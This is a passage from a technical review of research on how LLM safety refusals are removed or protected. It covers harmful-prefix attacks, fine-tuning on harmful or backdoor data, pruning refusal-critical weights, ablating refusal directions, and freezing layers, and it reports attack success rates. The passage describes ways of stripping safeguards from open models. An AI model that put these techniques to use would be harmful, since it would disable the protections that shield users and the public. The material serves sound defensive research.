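The weight is 1 at the start of training. If training makes a token ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, the weight falls to 0.02 with β_t = 2, so further learning at that position nearly stops. With β_t = 0.1, it falls only to 0.89. The model can therefore learn new content freely after the fifth token but can't move far from its original openings.

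The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning, with no harmful text supplied at the start of the answer. A warm-up raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The last column gives results for the recovery-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning without a warm-up.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Restrained loss | Restrained loss, warm-up | Recovery-trained model |
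|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 55.2 |
| Obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 | 53.9 |
| Backdoor, with its trigger | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Math word problems | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The paper's main comparison is between the restrained loss with a warm-up and the ordinary loss without one, which overstates how much the restrained loss helps in benign fine-tuning. In fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone removed most of the damage, and the restrained loss alone removed almost none. The restrained loss did make a large difference in fine-tuning on harmful examples, where the warm-up alone did nothing.

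Restraining every token equally was less successful because it also largely blocked useful learning. With β_t at 2 throughout, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was only 0.5%, but accuracy on math problems after fine-tuning on them was 2.1%, against 41.7% with the ordinary loss. Restraining mainly the first five tokens kept accuracy at 37.4%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter for refusal and that most of what customers want from fine-tuning depends on later tokens.

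A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could require this loss, but the loss can't protect a model with public weights, because an attacker can use the ordinary loss instead. The effect of recovery training is stored in the weights, so it is present in a public model too. But it was a weak defense against deliberate attack, since the last column shows that more than half of harmful requests still succeeded after training on 100 harmful examples.

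### Harmful text further into the answer

Later work tested whether recovery training had taught models to refuse at any point in an answer or only nearer the start. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' answers with harmful text up to thousands of tokens long, then searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. After 500 harmful tokens, the ordinary Gemma-2-9B chat model refused at most 1.3% of requests on any of four test sets, while a recovery-trained version refused between 47.0% and 61.3%. The protection was far from complete, but it extended well past the 100-token range that Qi and colleagues had trained on.

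Lyu and colleagues varied the position of the harmful text instead of its length, putting a short harmful passage partway through an answer that had begun as a refusal. Their version of recovery training always used 50-token harmful starts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it held the attack success rate to 9.0% when a 50-token harmful passage came first, but the rate was 22.3% when the passage came later. Training on passages at varied positions, chosen to be the most difficult for the model, reduced the rate for later passages to 3.4%, while the rate for passages at the start was about 11%. They conclude that a model needs to learn to turn away from harmful content wherever it begins, and that extending refusal a fixed distance from the start is not enough.

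Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the model's weights. Chat models are trained on text in which a fixed marker opens each of the assistant's turns, and refusals usually come right after it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the method copies the answer so far, adds the marker to the end of the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer.

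With this check, the ordinary Gemma model refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of requests after 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 harmful tokens without the check, but more than 95% after 500 harmful tokens with it. Neither model was retrained, so the ability to refuse must have remained in the weights while the harmful opening bypassed it. The check worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a DeepSeek model, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can turn the check off.

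In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, using LoRA at rank 32. After 50 updates, its refusal rate following a 100-token harmful start fell from 90% to 10%. Re-inserting the marker preserved refusal better, and a variant that reads the hidden states with a probe preserved it better still.

This result and the low rates for benign fine-tuning in the last column of the table above come from tests that measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Qi and colleagues asked harmful questions directly, so their model only had to open with a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model could still recover after a harmful start. The models and datasets also differed, but it is quite possible that benign training leaves the opening refusal in place while weakening the model's ability to recover,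 which a safety test with only direct questions would miss.

### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues treat shallow alignment as training that stopped too soon at later positions. They argue that early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every later prediction, while signals from later tokens weaken as they pass through a longer context. To find the undertrained positions, they look for base-favored tokens, which have a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model.

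The number of base-favored tokens is hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so when training raises some tokens' probabilities it must lower others, and those others are base-favored even if training has done everything it should. Bach and colleagues also counted more base-favored tokens at the start of answers to harmful requests (45) than later on (35), although safety training is supposed to be most complete at the start. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The researchers also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

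Their interventions are more persuasive. When they lowered the scores of base-favored tokens as Llama 3.1 8B wrote, the success rate of an attack with a four-token harmful start fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built the idea into training, with a penalty on the squared scores of the 100 most base-favored tokens at each position. A second term pulled the model toward a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the two versions:

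teacher scores = 1.2 × aligned scores − 0.2 × base scores

The table shows the results in percent before and after this training. The last two columns give a harmfulness measure on AdvBench after a later round of LoRA fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Lower values are safer.

| Model | Harmful start, before | Harmful start, after | Later fine-tuning, before | Later fine-tuning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
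| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 25.3 | 12.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 10.7 | 4.7 |

Bach and colleagues also tested recovery training on Llama-2-7B. With it, 0.8% of attacks with a harmful start succeeded, and the model scored the same 4.4 after later fine-tuning. The new method therefore performed about as well as recovery training on the only model where they compared the two. The results don't establish whether weakening signals cause shallow alignment.

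### Deciding before the reply begins

In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues proposed using the influence of an answer's opening words instead of trying to reduce it. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a decision such as COMPLY or REFUSE, and then the reply. They trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. In the simplest version, the model earns a reward if its final decision matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows.

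Across five tests of such conversations, this version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. With the instructions alone and no training, the averages were 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen3. With this version, only 58.5% of the Llama model's replies to attacks written by people were safe.

Unnecessary refusals rose sharply, though Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 30.0% to 54.4%, and the Qwen model's from 15.6% to 56.8%.

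The decision influences the reply. When Ma and colleagues wrote REFUSE into the untrained models' answers, every reply was safe. When they wrote COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones, so training had also changed how the models reply after a decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

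The protection is still fairly shallow by this measure. When the researchers wrote REFUSE followed by the start of a harmful reply, safety declined as the harmful text grew longer. Safety fell gradually in the Llama model, but the trained Qwen model soon did little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues designed the method to defend against attackers who control only the user's messages, so it offers little assurance against people who can edit the answer or retrain the weights.

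### Position in the answer and place in the weights

Shallow alignment refers to where in an answer the probabilities change, and it doesn't tell us which weights changed. The KL curve depends only on the models' outputs, so training could produce the same curve by altering early layers, late layers or all of them, with a low-rank or high-rank update.

Kwon's experiments illustrate the difference for layers. The useful part of the answer was near its beginning, but adding the harm direction at layer 8 or 12 of a 28-layer model brought back some refusals. For rank, Ma and colleagues trained a rank-32 adapter on every linear module, and its effect was still concentrated around the decision. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA run used the same rank but eroded a refusal that came 100 tokens into the answer.

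Qi and colleagues note that safety can be deep in more than one sense, and they list survival after further training as a separate sense. To find out which weights refusal depends on, researchers have to change or remove weights directly.

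## Deleting or freezing the small share of weights that refusal depends on

One direct way to find the weights behind refusal is to delete some and see whether the model still refuses. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2-Chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. To refuse, a model has to understand the request, recognize the harm in it and write a sensible answer, so a careless deletion can stop refusals by damaging these general abilities. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that refusal depends on and other tasks do not.

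### Scoring each weight and subtracting the shared ones

They used two sets of examples, one of harmful requests that the model had refused and one of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. On each set, they gave every weight w an importance score:

importance = average of | w × ∂L/∂w |

L is the loss, which falls as the model gives the recorded answer a higher probability. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, which changes it by −w, so the loss should change by about −w times the gradient. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.4, deletion raises the loss by about 0.2. The score is the size of this change, regardless of whether the loss rises or falls. It treats weights one at a time, so it can miss two weights if deleting either one has little effect but deleting both has a large effect.

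In each row of a weight matrix, Wei and colleagues listed the weights with the highest refusal scores, removed any that also ranked near the top for general ability, and deleted the weights still on the list. The example below uses an invented matrix with two rows and four columns, and takes the top two weights in each row.

| | Weights | Refusal scores | General scores | Top two, refusal | Top two, general | After deletion |
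|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4, −3, 1, 2 | 9, 7, 1, 2 | 8, 1, 2, 6 | 1st, 2nd | 1st, 4th | 4, 0, 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2, −5, 3 | 3, 8, 6, 1 | 1, 7, 2, 5 | 2nd, 3rd | 2nd, 4th | 1, 2, 0, 3 |

The first weight in row 1 has the highest refusal score of all, but it survives because general ability needs it too.

The version for ranks works on directions in a matrix's output. Wei and colleagues recorded what each matrix W produced while the model wrote refusals and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest output directions. They did the same for ordinary answers, then deleted

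(I − P_general) P_refusal W

P_refusal keeps the part of the output along the leading refusal directions, and I − P_general then removes the part of that along the leading general directions. Suppose the output is (3, 1), the refusal direction is the diagonal (1, 1) and general ability uses the first number. The part of the output along the diagonal is (2, 2). Setting the first number of that part to zero leaves (0, 2), and subtracting this from the output gives (3, −1). The first number of the output is unchanged, while the part along the diagonal has shrunk from (2, 2) to (1, 1). The deleted piece has low rank, so a LoRA update could make the same change.

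### What the deletions did

Wei and colleagues tested each edited model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. They measured general ability as average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning tests. The unedited 7B model complied with none of the plain requests and had an accuracy of 0.58. The table shows some of the edited models. In the sampling attack, the model answers each request five times, and the attack succeeds if any of those answers lacks a refusal phrase.

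| Deleted from the 7B model | Plain requests | Suffix attack | Sampling attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| At most 96 of 4,096 ranks | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Wei and colleagues conclude from results like these that refusal depends on about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, and that these can be separated from the ones general ability depends on. Deleting under 1% of the weights made the model very easy to attack, though it still refused most harmful requests that were asked plainly.

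The subtraction was essential. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores without subtracting any reduced accuracy to about 0.35, and deleting just the single most important rank reduced it to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer four. These models had lost nearly all their ability on these tests, and a phrase matcher would count their gibberish as compliance.

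By the same measure, the weight experiments caused a meaningful loss of general ability, since a fall from 0.58 to 0.51 is about a third of the way down to guessing. The rank experiments caused no such loss in the 7B model, but they were less successful on the 13B model. Most of the best settings for the 13B model kept accuracy at 0.60 or above but raised compliance with plain requests to only 0.30 to 0.41. The one setting that reached 0.91 compliance reduced accuracy to 0.52.

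Wei and colleagues also tried to locate refusal with probes. Probes on about half of the model's attention heads (the parallel units in the attention part) distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. Deleting the best-scoring heads removed refusal less effectively than the subtraction method did for the same loss of accuracy. Many parts of the model therefore carry information about harm, but refusal seems to depend on fewer parts.

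### Freezing the important weights during fine-tuning

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, a developer might protect it by keeping those weights fixed during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest refusal scores, apparently without the subtraction this time, and fine-tuned the 7B model on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of plain harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

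| Training examples | None frozen | 10% frozen | 19% frozen | 29% frozen | 48% frozen | 67% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Freezing helped when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples but did almost nothing with fifty. The smallest frozen set should have contained the weights whose deletion removed refusal, since those came from the top 8% or less of each row. Phrase matching may overstate all of these rates, since a GPT-4 judge found far fewer harmful answers when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca. But the whole table uses the same scoring, so comparisons within it are probably sound.

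Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original refusal mechanism. They take the idea from earlier work on GPT-2, in which the model could still produce toxic text after preference training but had learned to avoid the weights responsible. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also cites the freezing result, along with a method that freezes whole middle layers instead of scattered weights.

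New pathways are a reasonable guess, but the experiment fits other explanations too. Unfrozen weights in earlier layers can still change the hidden state that reaches a frozen weight, so training could remove the signal that the refusal weights respond to without building anything new. Training may also need to do little more than make a compliant opening more likely. Many small changes could do that, and with 67% of the weights frozen, about 2.2 billion could still change, roughly fifty times as many as a rank-16 adapter contains.

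Deciding between these explanations would require looking inside the fine-tuned model. If training built a bypass around the frozen weights, those weights should still respond to harmful requests much as before, and undoing the update in some small group of unfrozen weights should restore refusal. If training instead cut off the frozen weights' input, their response should have weakened, and patching in the original model's hidden state just before them should restore it. Wei and colleagues report neither test.

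### One refusal direction, then several

Refusal also looks concentrated when researchers examine hidden states instead of weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found a single direction in the hidden states that controlled refusal. They derived it from the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it caused refusals of harmless requests, including one Gemma model's refusal to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

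The effect of removing the direction varied between model families. When each model had its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests after removal was 79.2% for Qwen 7B but only 22.6% for Llama 2 7B. Without the system prompt, the rate for Llama 2 was 79.9%. So Llama 2 could still refuse many requests without the direction when it had its system prompt.

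Even if refusal depends on a single direction in the hidden state, it may not depend on a small number of weights. As *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) explains, each unit in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the unit is. The unit's contribution to refusal is the part of that vector along the refusal direction, so thousands of units in different layers could each contribute a little. To remove the direction permanently, Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the hidden state. The change to each matrix had rank one, but the edit was spread over the whole model, which makes it very different from deleting a few scattered weights.

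Later, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal both individually and in any mixture with non-negative amounts. These mixtures form a cone, and the search found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews this work and notes that researchers must allow for nonlinear effects when deciding whether two directions are separate mechanisms. It also describes evidence that one direction represents harmfulness and another produces refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

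*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing directions left several components of refusal in place.

These results do not overturn the original one, since five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few.

 

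### Whether sparsity explains the fragility

Wei and colleagues propose that refusal is fragile because it depends on a small share of the model's weights. The 3% they found depends on how the weights are chosen. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the sign of the importance score, which separates weights that hold back harmful answers from weights that promote them. Deleting the weights that hold back harmful answers removed refusal with about 1/2,600 as many weights as the older method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods' sets overlapped by only 0.02%. Refusal may therefore work like a chain of steps that can break at several points, in which case neither set is the single location of refusal.

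Other studies count whole MLP units, which are usually called neurons and have thousands of weights each. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single weight. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) copied the activity of selected neurons from a safety-trained model into a less safe version. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) switched neurons off in vision-language models and found backup neurons. In one Qwen model, successive searches found 76 neurons, then 22, then 7. The table lists these results alongside other behaviors that Orgad and colleagues measured.

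| Behavior | Study | Share of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Wei and colleagues | About 3% of weights | Deletion removed most refusals |
| Safe answers | *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* | 2.9% to 5.7% of neurons | Copying recovered over 90% of the safety gain |
| Refusal | *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | About 0.01% of neurons | Switching off cut refusal by 9% to 33% |
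| Writing harmful answers | Orgad and colleagues | 0.0005% to 0.001% of weights | Deletion sharply reduced harmful answers |
| Recalling facts | Orgad and colleagues | No separable set found | Deletion also damaged other abilities |

The percentages are not all directly comparable, but the last two rows come from the same method and suggest that sparsity is a property of some behaviors, not just a product of the search. For individual facts, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that researchers once reported "knowledge neurons" and that later work questioned whether these neurons hold the knowledge.

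The ability to write harmful answers also helps test whether sparsity is linked to fragility. Deleting the few weights critical to this ability suppressed it even when Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal and supplied a harmful opening. The effect was not durable, because fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the ability. Some of the new answers, however, had the form of harmful content without usable substance.

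Not every study finds safety separable. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined the strongest directions of the update that turns a base model into an aligned one. In five Llama and Qwen models, these directions amplified useful and harmful fine-tuning alike. This conflicts less with Wei and colleagues' result than it seems to, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not first subtract the directions that general ability needs. When Wei and colleagues skipped that subtraction, their deletions damaged both safety and general ability.

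The most direct test of sparsity as a cause is to make refusal less sparse. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained a model to prefer safe answers while switching off the neurons most important for refusal, a few at a time, so that it had to learn to refuse by other means. After training, they switched the original neurons back on and ran two neuron-deletion attacks and the direction-removal attack, repeating each attack's search on the new model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher means more harmful.

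| Model | First deletion attack, before → after | Second deletion attack, before → after | Direction removal, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

Some of this gain could come from the extra safety training, since ordinary jailbreak prompts also became less successful. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because an earlier defense called Circuit Breaker protected Llama 3 8B from jailbreak prompts about equally well, and the second deletion attack still scored 0.79 against it. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but repeats the search for important neurons throughout training, and reports near-zero success for both jailbreaks and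 neuron deletion.

Sparsity explains fairly well why refusal is easy to delete. It explains much less about why fine-tuning removes refusal, since this happened even when the important weights were frozen. Other accounts focus on the training process. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), for example, offers an explanation based on the curvature of the loss. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded fine-tuning attacks from the scope of their defense. Fine-tuning their models and the originals on the same hundred examples would show whether spreading refusal more widely also makes it last longer.

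## Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

When Wei and colleagues froze individually chosen weights in Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuning on fifty harmless examples still removed most refusals. If refusal depends on a known stretch of layers, a developer who runs a fine-tuning service could freeze those whole layers instead, and refusal might survive. Like the restrained loss that Qi and colleagues proposed, this defense works only where the developer controls the training run.

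### A band of middle layers

In *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a safety-trained model begins to treat harmful and harmless requests differently. They did this in two steps, which Baek describes in slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*.

The first step compares the hidden states of two prompts at the last token, layer by layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Some pairs contained two harmless questions, and others contained one harmless and one harmful question. In the middle layers, the mixed pairs became clearly less similar than the harmless pairs. As a hypothetical example, if the average similarity at one layer were 0.97 for harmless pairs and 0.90 for mixed ones, the angles would be about 14 and 26 degrees,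 a gap of 12 degrees.

Base models without safety training did not show this pattern, so Li, Yao and colleagues concluded that safety training creates it. Probes could still tell the two kinds of prompt apart in base models almost as well. Both results can hold because a probe can pick up a difference that is only a small part of the hidden state, while cosine similarity compares the whole vector.

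The second step sets the edges of the band. The researchers multiplied the weights of a run of layers by a constant greater than 1 and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Then they extended the run by one layer and counted again. They treated the added layer as part of the safety mechanism if refusals rose and as outside it if refusals fell. The resulting bands were layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

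The defense is ordinary full fine-tuning with the band frozen. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the conference version of the paper, reports that this largely preserved refusal and did not hurt performance on the new task. It is less clear how hard the test was. The abstract of the first version mentions only ordinary data and backdoor data without malicious content, and Lee and colleagues describe the evaluation in much the same way. Baek lists four kinds of data covered in the conference version, including harmful data, but points out that the researchers used few models and a small private set of questions.

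Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat the search in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They ran the first step with ten different sets of prompts and found a consistent zone of middle layers, but they could not reproduce the second step, which gave no unique band across three sets. They had to build their own GPT-4 judge for the second step, so scoring may explain some of the failure. For now, there is decent evidence for a rough zone but not for its exact edges.

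Li, Su and colleagues also tested three methods that select smaller parts of a model. They measured overlap as the number of parts selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one. For the gradient-based scores that Wei and colleagues used, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.46, and it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 once they removed the weights needed for general ability. These values are far below the 1 that a fixed set of safety weights would give, but also far above chance, since ten random selections of 1% of the weights would share practically nothing.

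### Patching a damaged model layer by layer

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) located refusal differently, starting from models that had already lost it. They used six open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 8B (which has the same base model but different safety training), OLMo 2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They fine-tuned each on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, using a rank-16 adapter on the attention matrices. All six models refused more than 90% of AdvBench requests before fine-tuning, but only 0% to 6% after training on 100 examples.

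They then used activation patching to find the layers where an intact hidden state would restore refusal. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

1. The intact and damaged models read the same prompt. At layer 15, the intact model's hidden states replace the damaged model's for every token of the prompt.
2. The damaged model's own layers 16 to 31 process these states and produce the next token.
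3. Both models receive that token. The intact model's new hidden state at layer 15 again replaces the damaged one, and this continues until the answer is complete.
4. Phrase matching scores the answer, and a second check excludes gibberish.

The researchers repeated this at other layers. The floor is the damaged model's refusal rate with no patch. The ceiling is its refusal rate with the patch at the last layer, after which no damaged layers run. The transition depth is the shallowest measured layer at which patching brings refusal to at least half the ceiling.

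In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Across three training runs, the refusal rate was 0.00 to 0.05 when patching at layer 12, 0.77 to 0.91 at layer 15, and 0.90 to 0.93 at layer 18. The ceiling was 0.92 to 0.96, so the transition depth was 15 in all three runs. Measurements were taken only every three layers in this part of the network, so the true transition could be a layer or two lower. Defining the transition at a quarter or three quarters of the ceiling gave the same layer.

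To check whether any foreign hidden state could turn a harmful answer into a stock refusal, Lee and colleagues patched in the intact state from a different prompt. At layer 18, the refusal rate was 0.90 to 0.95 with the correct prompt's state, 0.47 to 0.55 with another harmful prompt's state, and at most 0.07 with a harmless prompt's state. So the patch carries information about harm, some of it specific to the request.

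Models differed in how much of the hidden state had to be restored. The researchers took the difference between the intact and damaged states and added back only its strongest direction. At layer 22 of OLMo 2 13B, this and the full patch both gave a refusal rate of 1.00. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, the full patch gave 0.95, but the single direction gave 0.03 or less.

### Freezing layers 0 to 17

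Patching at layer 15 restored refusal even though fine-tuning had also changed layers 16 to 31, which suggests that the layers up to the transition are the ones to protect. The transition was at layer 17 on average in earlier runs, so Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack on the remaining 14 layers.

The defense failed to preserve refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model refused 0–1% of requests, down from 92–96% before the attack. Because layers 0 to 17 were frozen, the hidden state leaving layer 17 was the same as the intact model would produce for the same text. The later layers therefore received the input that had restored refusal in the patching test, but the model still complied.

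The researchers ran a second round of patching to see what had changed. The next table gives the transition depth in Llama-3.1-8B after they froze different numbers of layers and then trained the model on 100 harmful examples.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three training runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 or 30 |
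| 0 to 27 | 30 or above |

Freezing the first six layers did not change the transition. When the frozen layers included layer 15, the transition moved up by 12 or 13 layers, well past the first trainable layers. Patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 then restored almost no refusal.

The reverse patch gave a consistent result. When the researchers put the attacked model's hidden state into the intact model at layer 28, refusal fell from at least 0.93 to 0.00. When they instead used the hidden state of a model fine-tuned on harmless data, refusal was between 0.78 and 0.85. The upper layers had also changed more than in the unrestricted attack. As more layers were frozen, the total size of the update fell to 0.55 of the unrestricted one, but the average change to each matrix still being trained rose to 1.57 times its former size.

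A toy calculation shows how both patching results can be true. Let s be the strength of the signal about harm that the lower layers send up, and w the strength with which the upper layers turn that signal into refusal. The tendency to refuse is s × w, and both start at 1. Suppose unrestricted fine-tuning cuts s to 0.1 and w to 0.8, which leaves a tendency of 0.08. Patching s back to 1 raises the tendency to 0.8, so refusal appears to have been lost in the lower layers. If s is instead frozen at 1 during fine-tuning, cutting w to 0.08 gives the same tendency of 0.08, and patching s has no effect because s was never damaged.

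Patching after the first attack tests the upper layers only in the state that attack left them. Unrestricted training could reduce refusal by changing the lower layers, so it did not have to make the upper layers insensitive to the signal from intact lower layers. When the lower layers were frozen, training could fit the harmful examples only by changing how the upper layers responded to that signal.

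### The same attack on six models

Lee and colleagues froze the layers of each of the other five models up to, or close to, its transition depth and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates are again the share of AdvBench requests the model refused, and ranges cover three training runs.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal after attack | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, layers frozen |
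|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.00–0.01 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.00–0.03 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.00–0.02 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.00–0.01 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.00 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.00–0.01 | 36–40 | 43 |

The loss of refusal is the same in every model, but the evidence that the damage moved is much stronger for Llama than for the rest. Patching inside the frozen region has no effect because the two models are identical there, so the new transition has to lie above the boundary. In Tulu and OLMo 2 7B, it was only two layers above, which is weaker evidence that the damage moved. Patching the first unfrozen layer recovered well under half of refusal in all six models, which shows that the damage spreads over several layers.

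Freezing more than half of a model might weaken an attack by leaving less to train. To test whether the position of the frozen layers mattered, and not only their number, the researchers also froze the same number of layers at the other end of each network. Refusal after 100 examples was at most 0.07 in those runs, so by this measure the choice of end made little difference.

Freezing layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B failed with full fine-tuning as well as with LoRA, again leaving refusal at 0.00 to 0.01. The researchers then froze the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for their four models, again using full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The control in the next table froze an equally wide band of higher layers.

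| Model | Published band | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, band frozen | Refusal, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | 0.01–0.13 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | 0.01–0.09 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

Only Gemma shows a possible benefit from freezing, and the control did better in one of its three runs. If the original evaluation used only ordinary and backdoor data, the two papers tested different things. If it included harmful data, as Baek lists, their results conflict. The amount of harmful data is a likely reason, because freezing did much better in smaller attacks.

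### Answers that neither refuse nor help

With 100 harmful examples, the second scorer, Llama Guard, rated fewer answers unsafe when the researchers froze the layers up to the transition depth, although freezing had looked useless by the first scorer's results. Freezing the other end of the network had much less effect, and in most models none. The first three columns below give the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe. The last column counts the answers, out of 300, that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase.

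| Model | Nothing frozen | Up to transition frozen | Other end frozen | Safe without refusal, up to transition frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 | 27 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 | 96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 | 161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 | 74 |
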